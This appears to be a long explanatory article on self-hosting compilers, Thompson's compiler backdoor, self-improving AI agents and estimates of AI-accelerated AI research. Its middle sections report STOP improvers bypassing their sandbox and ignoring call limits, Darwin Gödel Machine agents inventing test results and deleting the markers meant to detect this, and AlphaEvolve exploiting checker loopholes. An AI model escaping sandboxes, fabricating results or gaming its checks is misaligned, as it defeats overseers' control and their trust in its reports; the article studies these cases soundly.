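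Some developers already find it hard to go back to working without AI. One of METR's participants said that his head would explode if he did too much the old way, and compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. His remark shows that he disliked working without AI, not that he had become worse at it. Neither METR nor Chen and Stratton tested whether people who delegate lose skills. To find out, researchers could have some developers work with AI and others without it for several months, then give everyone the same tasks to do unaided. They would face the same problem METR did, because the people who rely on AI most would be the least willing to join the group without it.

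Most programmers can no longer write machine code, and this has done little harm because compilers are reliable enough that hardly anyone has to check their output. People still have to catch agents' mistakes, so losing the skill to do so would do more harm. Brooks thought one of the best ways to improve software was to find and train the next generation of great designers. That will be harder if companies stop giving beginners the small tasks they used to learn from.

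### Jobs

Some companies have announced layoffs because of AI, while others have announced that they will hire more engineers. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment in either direction, and for agents they could rule out a decline of more than 2.9%. They measured a firm's employment by counting the people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn.

Their estimate for engineers, whom they counted by activity in Jellyfish's records, is much less precise. It rules out only declines of more than 13.8%, so a firm with 100 engineers could have lost 13 because of agents without contradicting the result. A stable total could also hide a shift from junior to senior engineers.

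The comparison between firms would also miss job losses that are the same across firms. If every firm hires fewer engineers because its managers expect AI to do the work soon, employment falls equally at firms that have adopted agents and firms that have not, and the method would find no effect.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives, who on balance expected AI to reduce total employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies mostly expected to cut routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones more often expected to add technical positions. The survey covered all occupations, so it is weak evidence about programmers in particular. Most of the firms used AI only superficially, mainly through subscriptions, and their hiring plans may change once they use it more.

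## Tools that work on their own code

Engineers also have to maintain their tools, and some of those tools can do part of that work on their own code. Compilers have compiled their own source code since the early 1960s. Since 2023, researchers have built AI systems that rewrite parts of the software they run on.

### How a compiler compiles itself

A compiler is self-hosting if it can compile its own source code. Developers usually write C compilers in C or the closely related C++, so they need a working compiler before they can use the new one. They can write a simple first version in another language, or run the new compiler on an interpreter, a program that runs source code without translating it first. At MIT in 1962, Tim Hart and Mike Levin wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp, ran it on the existing Lisp interpreter and gave it its own source code. It produced a machine-code version of itself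 that no longer needed the interpreter.

Once a compiler exists, each version can build the next. GCC does this in three stages:

```
stage 1 = old compiler applied to the new source
stage 2 = stage 1 applied to the new source
stage 3 = stage 2 applied to the new source
```

Stage 1 translates programs by the new rules, but the old compiler produced its machine code, so it normally differs from stage 2. Stages 2 and 3 should be identical because the compilers that built them, stages 1 and 2, are translations of the same source code and should produce the same output from the same input. According to the GCC manual page *Makefile Targets*, the build compares stages 2 and 3 to make sure the compiler is running properly. The third build is useless without this comparison, according to a reply in the GCC help mailing list thread *Is configure (with bootstrap) same as configuring in three build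 directories*.

When another round changes nothing, the process has reached a fixed point. This is good evidence that the compiler translates its own code correctly, but the compiler can still mistranslate kinds of code that it doesn't contain. For example, if the compiler never calculates with fractions, a bug in how it handles them won't affect any stage, so stages 2 and 3 will still match.

### Why the second round adds no speed

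Suppose a compiler takes 100 seconds to compile its own source code. A developer adds an optimisation that cuts the running time of compiled programs by 20% and takes almost no time to apply.

| Compiler at work | Applies the optimisation | Is itself optimised | Time to compile the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | no | no | 100 seconds |
| Stage 1 | yes | no | 100 seconds |
| Stage 2 | yes | yes | 80 seconds |
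| Stage 3 | yes | yes | 80 seconds |

A hundredth build would also take 80 seconds, because every build from stage 2 onwards produces the same program. The compiler runs faster but has no new optimisations, so any further gain has to come from somebody with a new idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has used this example in arguments about self-improving machines.

A compiler could spend the saved time searching for better code, as Massalin's superoptimizer did. In 100 seconds it could now try 25% more candidates. But if each position has ten possible instructions, adding one instruction to the sequences multiplies the number of candidates by ten, so trying 25% more lengthens the sequences it can search by about a tenth of an instruction.

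Profile-guided optimisation can reduce the 80 seconds further. The build first produces a compiler with counters that record how often each branch runs, then uses it to compile some typical code, often the compiler's own source. The final build uses these counts, for example to place the instructions of a common branch one after another so that the processor rarely has to jump. GCC's build has stages named "profile" and "feedback" for this. According to LLVM's documentation, users have reported that the method cuts Clang's compile times by 20%, which would bring the example down to 64 seconds. Repeating the process is hardly worthwhile, because how often a branch runs doesn't depend on how fast the machine code is, so the second set of counts would be much like the first.

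### The Futamura projections

Applying a tool to itself can also produce a new kind of tool. Suppose the web shop has a function with two inputs:

```
int discounted(int percent, int goods) {
    return goods - goods * percent / 100;
}
```

If the discount is always ten percent, a program called a partial evaluator can fill in the 10 and return a function that needs only `goods`. The partial evaluator, traditionally called `mix`, takes a program and part of that program's input, and returns a program that takes the rest.

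In 1971, Yoshihiko Futamura of Hitachi considered what happens when the program is an interpreter. An interpreter has two inputs, a source program and the data for that program. Three formulas now carry Futamura's name:

```
mix(interpreter, source) = compiled program
mix(mix, interpreter)    = compiler
mix(mix, mix)            = compiler generator
```

In the first formula, `mix` fills in the source program. The remaining program takes only the data and gives the same results, so it is a compiled version of the source program.

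In the second formula, `mix` is itself the program being specialised, since it also has two inputs. Filling in the interpreter leaves a compiler, a program that takes any source program and returns a compiled version. The third formula produces a program that takes any interpreter and returns a compiler for that interpreter's language.

Here too the process reaches a fixed point. Feeding `mix` to the compiler generator gives `mix(mix, mix)`, which is the compiler generator again.

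The formulas guarantee correct results but not fast ones. A trivial `mix` could pack the interpreter and the source program into one file, which would satisfy the first formula but save no time. In Copenhagen in the mid-1980s, Neil Jones, Peter Sestoft and Harald Søndergaard built the first partial evaluator that could usefully process itself. GraalVM now uses the first formula to run languages such as JavaScript and Ruby quickly.

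### A fault with no trace in the source

Self-hosting has an awkward consequence, which Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. In C, `\n` stands for the newline character, which computers store as the number 10. A C compiler written in C can handle it like this:

```
if (next == 'n') return '\n';
```

The number 10 doesn't appear in this line. The existing compiler inserts it when it translates the `'\n'` on the right, and each new compiler passes it on to the next.

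Suppose a developer wants to add `\v`, the vertical tab, whose character code is 11. The old compiler doesn't recognise `\v`, so the developer writes `return 11;` once, builds the compiler, and then changes the line to `return '\v';` like the others. If the developer had typed 12 by mistake the first time, the finished source code would look correct, but every compiler built from it would still produce 12. Stages 2 and 3 would match because both would contain the same mistake.

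Thompson pointed out that somebody could plant a fault this way on purpose. In his example, an altered compiler adds a back door when it compiles the Unix login program. A second alteration makes it add both alterations again whenever it compiles a compiler, so their author can delete them from the source. Thompson concluded that checking source code, however carefully, cannot establish that a program is safe to run. The attack becomes harder to sustain as other people change the compiler's source code over the years, because the altered compiler has to keep recognising it.

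David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler that does not share the fault:

```
first  = second compiler applied to the suspect compiler's source
result = first applied to the same source
compare result with the suspect compiler
```

Because another compiler produced `first`, its machine code differs from the suspect compiler's, but it should behave as the source specifies. If the suspect compiler came from compiling that source with itself, it should be identical to `result`. In the example, the second compiler has the correct 11 for `\v`, so `first` and `result` have it too. The suspect compiler has 12, so the comparison exposes the fault.

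Wheeler later carried out the procedure on GCC and used it to expose a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler from Wolfgang Goerigk's research. The second compiler can be slow and even have bugs, as long as they don't affect this one job. But a match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so the procedure won't catch a mistake that is visible in the source.

### What an AI system can change about itself

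Wheeler's comparison and GCC's both require that the same source always produces the same output. Two runs of a language model on the same program will usually produce different "improved" versions, so researchers can't tell whether a self-editing agent works by looking for a fixed point. They usually score each version instead and keep those that score well, so the quality of the result is limited by the quality of the scoring.

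Which part of the system changes also matters. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and Σ is the scaffold around it, including its prompts, memory and tools.

- Editing the scaffold changes Σ and leaves the model as it was.
- Editing training code has no effect on the model already in use. It may make the next model better or cheaper, once somebody trains one.
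- Changing the weights alters the model itself. In a method called STaR, from 2022, a model worked through problems, and its developers trained it further on the reasoning that had led to correct answers.

Most systems described as self-improving edit only the scaffold.

### STOP

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a scoring function, prompts GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code. They scored each version of the improver by the average quality of the programs it produced on a set of tasks.

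The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string had a label saying whether certain hidden positions contained an odd number of ones, some labels were wrong, and the program had to predict the labels of other strings. Average accuracy on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. The researchers then took one of the better improvers, from the fourth round, and tried it on five other tasks without any further changes:

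| Task | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Bit puzzle without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Dividing a network in two (max-cut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| String puzzle from a contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

GPT-4 mostly wrote search methods that programmers already used elsewhere, such as keeping several of the best versions and improving each one. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, couldn't do this reliably. Only 3 of its 25 runs improved the result by at least 3%, and the average result got worse. A self-editing system needs a model that makes more useful changes than harmful ones, because after a harmful change the damaged system has to repair itself.

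STOP's scoring function also had a flaw that gave some programs an "accuracy" of more than 1,000% when they returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape. This can happen if, for example, the function compares each of 100 predictions with all 100 labels but still divides the number of matches by 100.

GPT-4 also sometimes removed restrictions. The original improver ran generated code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment. Of 10,000 attempted improvements, 0.42% showed signs of running code outside the sandbox. Adding a comment against changing the sandbox setting didn't help; the rate was then 0.46%. In one version, efficiency was listed as the reason for bypassing the sandbox. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce limits on the number of model calls, programs that ignored the limits performed better, so they were selected.

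### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a coding agent. The agent is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. A real agent cannot produce such proofs, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

The first agent ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent receives the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower. Keeping lower-scoring versions proved useful, as the best agent's ancestors included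 two that had done worse than their parents.

After 80 rounds, the score on tasks from SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included editing a file by replacing a piece of its text, and having a model choose the best of several attempts at a task.

The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The transfer results are therefore better evidence of improvement. When Zhang and colleagues ran the SWE-bench agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19% and the best scored 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, they scored 23% and 33% respectively.

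Much of the gain came from starting with a poor scaffold. In 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on the full SWE-bench Verified with a simple, human-written scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed two weeks and a lot of paid model usage to reach about the same level. The experiment met its goal of making improvements without people designing them, but it did not show that agents could design better scaffolds than people.

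In a side experiment, the system gamed its score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out results for tests it had never run, in plain text that looked like a tool's output. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code record special markers whenever it really used a tool, and looked for the same markers in the model's text. One agent earned the maximum score of 2.0 after two changes by removing the markers, against instructions. It still invented test results, but the detector could no longer catch them. Another agent solved part of the problem honestly and scored 1.67. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from these agents, and gaming was more frequent when agents could see it.

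### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

Several later systems build on this design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parent agents by their descendants' results rather than their own current scores, which, as *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) explains, are not always a good guide to how much their descendants will improve.

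*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thoroughly tested successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the earlier system, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change, and agents couldn't edit it. A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that makes changes in one program, and it can edit both. The model's weights and the scoring still stay fixed.

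On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the older system. They did better than it outside programming. In predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, they improved from 0% to 71%, compared with 59% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task. This difference was not statistically significant, and the starting score of zero is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format.

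To find out whether the hyperagents had become better at improving agents, the researchers moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the part that makes changes fixed and gave it 50 rounds:

| What came from the earlier runs | Median improvement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the part that does the task | 10 percentage points |
| Only the part that makes changes | 62 percentage points |
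| Both | 63 percentage points |

This is good evidence that the system had learned something general about making changes. Among other things, it had added a record of earlier scores and notes on what had and hadn't worked. But the advantage nearly disappeared in a longer experiment. After 200 rounds in which the agents could edit everything, those with a head start scored 64% and those without one scored 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

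*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision levels off if the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same, as with a self-compiling compiler, and can keep accelerating only if that set grows. It is still a hypothesis that rewriting a scaffold can make the set grow while the model stays fixed, and the paper proposes an experiment to test it.

### AlphaEvolve and the code that trains models

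Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025) has affected the training of the Gemini models it runs on. A person marks the parts of a program that may change and writes a function that scores the result. Gemini models propose edits, and the system runs and scores each new version. It stores good versions in a database and draws on them for later prompts. It can also develop its own prompt instructions this way, but it mostly works on other programs.

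One of those programs was a kernel (a small routine for AI chips) that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing the matrices into blocks, which made the kernel 23% faster on average. Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%, so the kernel must have taken up about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

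The improved kernel makes it cheaper to train a future Gemini, which may then run a better AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far moderate and say this loop takes months. A compiler can compile itself in 80 seconds, but a second round brings no further improvement.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company regularly used the AlphaEvolve system to help design its AI chips. The system had found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory) in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. It had also suggested compiler optimisations that reduced the storage space software needs by nearly 9%. The company gives these figures without the measurements behind them.

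AlphaEvolve can exploit weaknesses in its scoring too. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which it found loopholes in the program that checked its answers. If a checker tests a condition only at certain points, for example, a formula that breaks the condition everywhere in between can still get full marks. The researchers limited this risk for the changes to Google's own systems. The kernel's new rule could affect only its speed, and they tested it on matrix sizes that AlphaEvolve had not used in its search.

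### A C compiler written by agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a C compiler, one of the oldest kinds of programming tool, from scratch in February 2026. They wrote about 100,000 lines in two weeks, for just under $20,000 in model usage. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

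Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of his effort into the tests and the environment, and wrote no detailed design. Each agent created a small text file to claim a task so that no other agent would take it, completed the task, and then went on to the next one.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. But compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, and all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini therefore used GCC as a test oracle. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the new compiler, and the script could narrow it down further. The agents could then work on different bugs.

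The new compiler cannot repeat GCC's check on itself, because the agents wrote it in Rust and it compiles only C. It also still needs GCC in places. An ordinary PC starts Linux with 16-bit code that must fit into 32 kilobytes, and the agents' version came to more than 60, so GCC compiles this part instead. Even with all optimisations on, the new compiler produces slower programs than GCC does with all optimisations off. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke something that had worked, and Carlini could not get the model to improve the compiler much further.

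Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code. Willison (2026) reports that Lattner was generally impressed and compared it to a competent textbook compiler, the kind a strong team of students might write early in a project. Lattner also thought that some of the design served to pass the tests and would not generalise well. Some early users complained that, on their computers, the compiler could not find the standard files it needed to compile a program that prints "Hello, world".

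The agents had no internet access, but the model's training data probably included several C compilers, and C has excellent test suites that people spent decades writing. Few new programming tools start with either advantage. According to Willison's summary, Lattner concluded that AI automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

### Coding agents that write their own product

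Coding agents now write much of their own code and the software they run on. In September 2025, the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer reported the Claude Code team's estimate that the tool had written about 90% of its own code. Alexander Embiricos, who led the development of Codex at OpenAI, told Ars Technica that December that Codex had built most of Codex. Both are the makers' own estimates, and they have all the problems of counting lines of code. The two large ports to Rust are easier to verify. Claude translated Bun, which Claude Code runs on, and GitHub's engineers used Copilot to translate Copilot's own runtime.

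In all these cases the agents edited the scaffold and did not change the model. A faster runtime reduces waiting, but the model still writes code of the same quality, much as a compiler sped up from 100 seconds to 80 still produces the same output. People also still set the goals. The Darwin Gödel Machine chose its next feature based on its failures on a benchmark, but engineers at Anthropic and GitHub decided that a port was worth doing and what would count as success.

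A new scaffold can still change what a model can do, as the jump from 19% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* points out a resulting gap in AI companies' safety frameworks. The companies test models with good scaffolds but schedule new assessments around model training, so an agent can rewrite its scaffold between assessments without anyone examining the result.

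## Whether self-applied tools speed up their own progress

In recursive self-improvement, a system's improvements to itself make it better at making further improvements. A compiler that has compiled itself doesn't meet this definition, because it runs faster but gets no better at finding new optimisations. Tim Tyler, a programmer who had worked on refactoring tools, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online between 2008 and 2010 about whether programming tools had already begun to improve themselves recursively.

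### Tyler and Yudkowsky

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Tyler's *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* argues that an explosion doesn't require such a machine, only an intelligent system that can change its own algorithm. Tyler thought people and their computers already formed one. For example, nobody could design a modern processor without computers, and people use computers with new processors to design the next ones.

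Tyler's main evidence came from programming. When he started, he wrote machine code for a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory. The screen used most of it, and he spent much of his time making programs fit into the rest. High-level languages had since taken over most of that work. Refactoring tools made once-intractable changes feasible, and other programs detected errors and ran tests. Tyler expected machines to gradually take over more of the work, including changes to their own source code.

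He saw no reason for progress to jump suddenly when people finally stopped taking part. By then, machines would be writing most of the code, so progress would already be fast. People would still review the machines' code, but less often as they gained confidence in the results.

Yudkowsky's counterexample was the self-optimising compiler, which speeds itself up once and then stops improving. He thought a process applied to itself was unlikely to progress steadily. It would stall if its output was flat or bounded, but keep accelerating if each improvement made the next one sufficiently easier. An AI could then suddenly become far more intelligent once it passed what he called a "threshold of criticality".

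Tyler asked whether Yudkowsky meant that compilers lacked "insight", as if a machine either had insight or didn't. In his experience, a machine's understanding of how to change code came in a vast number of small pieces, which went into better and better refactoring tools over decades. Another participant replied that the machines were not writing the code for any of those pieces, and that if they could do so faster than people, their self-improvement would be different from what Tyler described.

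That reply was right about the tools of the time. People wrote every precondition in a refactoring tool, so the tool improved only as fast as they could think of new ones. But Tyler's self-improving system included those people, and better tools helped them write the next tools. The combined system can therefore improve itself even when people write each step, but they limit how fast it improves, because faster software doesn't make people think faster.

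The economist Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky that growth in one thing can feed growth in another without the growth speeding up. Yudkowsky suggested judging the strength of such a feedback loop by imagining the work without the tool. He guessed that Intel would lose little speed if its engineers had to design chips on ten-year-old computers. A former Intel employee disagreed, saying that chip design relied so heavily on simulations that slower computers would make it take correspondingly longer. But he also said that developing new manufacturing processes required physical experiments, many of which faster computers would not speed up.

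### When each gain brings another

Whether a loop stalls or runs away depends on *k*, the size of each further gain relative to the gain that brought it about. Suppose a new tool adds 10 percentage points to a team's productivity. If *k* is 0.5, the team uses the extra productivity to gain another 5 points, then 2.5, and so on:

```
10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... = 10 / (1 - 0.5) = 20
```

The gains never stop, but they add up to only 20 points. For any *k* below 1, the total is the first gain divided by 1 − *k*. If *k* is 1 or more, the gains don't shrink, so the total grows without limit.

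| *k* | Second gain | Third gain | Total after ten gains | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 | 65 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 12 | 14.4 | 260 | no limit |

The self-compiling compiler belongs in the top row. Yudkowsky's "threshold of criticality" corresponds to a *k* of 1. A nuclear chain reaction has the same threshold, and dies out if each atom that splits causes, on average, fewer than one other to split. Tyler's examples show that *k* was above zero for people and their tools together, but they don't show how far above.

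People also keep having ideas of their own. If these ideas add 10 points every year and *k* is 0.5, the yearly gains are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 points, and they approach 20. The tools therefore at most double the pace of progress. A company whose progress has become twice as fast may be close to its maximum pace, or partway through an acceleration that continues.

The pace can also rise suddenly even if machines take over the work gradually. With the same steady supply of human ideas, the pace approaches 1 / (1 − *k*) times what people would achieve alone. Increasing *k* from 0.5 to 0.6 raises this multiple from 2 to 2.5, but increasing *k* from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from 5 to 10. Tyler could therefore be right about how machines will take over the work but wrong about how smooth progress would be.

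*k* can also change from round to round. It may start at 1.2 and fall by 0.1 each time because the team uses up its best ideas first. The gains are then 10, 12, 13.2, 13.2, 11.9 and 9.5 points. The first few rounds look like the start of an explosion, but the gains then shrink toward zero and total about 84 points.

### Forethought's models

The research organisation Forethought has studied the same condition for AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI researchers while the number of computer chips stayed fixed. Any improvement would then have to come from software, which includes training methods, data and scaffolds.

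If somebody makes the software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling is harder, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Progress accelerates if the additional researchers more than make up for the added difficulty.

Eth and Davidson looked for evidence in past human progress, comparing how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. If efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, each doubling of researchers brings two doublings of efficiency, which is more than enough for acceleration. In one of their examples, the computing power needed to run image recognition at a fixed level of quality fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research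 effort grew.

The comparison favours Yudkowsky's runaway case, but some of the progress may have come from the additional computing power researchers got for experiments over those years. With a fixed number of chips, more AI researchers would have to share the same computers. Eth and Davidson consider this a major obstacle, along with the months it takes to train a new model, but think more efficient experiments and training could overcome both.

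*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also from Forethought, sets out the usual formula, in which *A* is the efficiency of the software and *L* is the amount of research labour:

```
growth of A = constant * L^λ * A^(1 - β)
```

The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With fixed chips, *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and the formula becomes:

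```
growth of A = constant * A^(1 + λ - β)
```

If λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, for example, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the infinitely many later ones take less than seven years in total. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so progress continues but slows down.

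No real system will reach infinity, so the paper treats the model's prediction of infinite growth as a sign that something outside the model must limit growth. One candidate is the generation time, which is the length of one round of improvement. If training a better model always takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve rounds a year. Growth can still be extremely fast, but it can't reach infinity by a fixed date, however large each improvement is. A runaway process would probably slow down once nobody could shorten the rounds any further.

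### Kwa's estimate from lines of code

Measuring λ and β is hard, so researchers have also looked for direct signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI didn't help with the other half. He then used a standard formula from economics for work that needs two ingredients:

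```
researcher output = code^0.5 * other work^0.5
                  = 8^0.5 * 1^0.5
                  = 2.83
```

The exponent is 0.5 because researchers spend half their time coding. With this exponent, each addition of code raises productivity by less than the last, so eight times as much code makes a researcher only 2.83 times as productive. Under Amdahl's law, which assumes a fixed mix of work, productivity could at most double. Kwa's formula assumes that researchers can replace some of the other work with more code, for example by running an experiment instead of reasoning about it.

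Kwa also varied how easily code could replace other work, and the result hardly changed. If more of either were useless without more of the other, researchers would have had no reason to write eight times as much code. If code could replace other work almost perfectly, they would have moved nearly all their time to coding, so part of the eightfold increase would have come from the extra time spent coding.

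Research also needs computing power for experiments, which more productive researchers don't automatically get. Following a suggestion by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa raised researcher output to the power of 0.55 and estimated that coding agents made Anthropic's overall research progress about 1.77 times as fast. For progress to be twice as fast, researchers would have had to be about 3.5 times as productive.

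All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. Models may write more lines for the same function. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers with comparable tasks in both conditions added about 1.83 times as much code when they could use AI, though the uncertainty range was wide (1.22 to 2.57). People also ask agents for code they would never have bothered to write, such as a minor single-use tool. Nate Rush, also of METR, objected to Kwa that the argument would fail if models wrote 1.5 times as many lines as necessary and about half the code had very little value.

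Kwa's basic formula shows how much these objections matter:

| Assumption about the code | Increase in useful code | Researcher output | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line as valuable as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.83 times as many lines for the same function | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.5 times as many lines, half of them nearly worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

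Kwa doubts that long-winded code explains most of the increase. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times over the next two quarters. To explain that rise, models would have had to become much more long-winded in half a year. This doesn't answer the objection about useless code, since the amount of it could easily have grown as code became easier to produce. Some of the new code also went into products like Claude Code, which bring in customers but may not advance research.

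He settled on about 2.5 times for researcher output. Even the lowest row would mean that self-applied tools are having a real effect on AI research. But an estimate for one quarter can't show whether *k* is above or below 1.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure, about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

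METR based its public estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The estimate depends heavily on the method, as the figures in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) show:

| Estimate | Current pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
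| Index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons why including other developers' models lowers the estimate. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

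Progress could speed up for reasons other than AI, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably played a part in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this to a pace about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Kwa got a similar figure, 1.8, from lines of code, but the two estimates cover different periods and rest on very different assumptions.

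The 80% figure is the most important number for the dispute, and it has the least public support. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR says the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic didn't pay METR for the work but supplied free model usage. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

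Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that a factor of two was plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

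Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models could reflect one large step at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise as fast as before. That would be a one-time gain, like the gain from a compiler. The scores of unreleased models fit a faster trend better than a single step, but those scores also come from Anthropic.

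### What a doubled pace requires

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if the overall pace of AI progress has doubled, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten, with a large margin of error. Cotra reasons that training compute has not grown any faster, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to make up for it. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding software improvements, labour has to rise by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Researchers also use up easy ideas faster when they work faster, so they need still more help to keep up the pace.

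Anthropic's staff informally report that its internal models make them about 12 times as productive. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff in May for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Under Greenblatt's exponent, the same doubling would require only a 3.5-fold increase in researcher output, so people who agree about the doubling can still disagree by a factor of three about the increase in output that caused it.

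*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into three stages to examine whether it is strong enough to keep accelerating: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort brings better models. The *k* for the whole loop is the product of the three stages' strengths.

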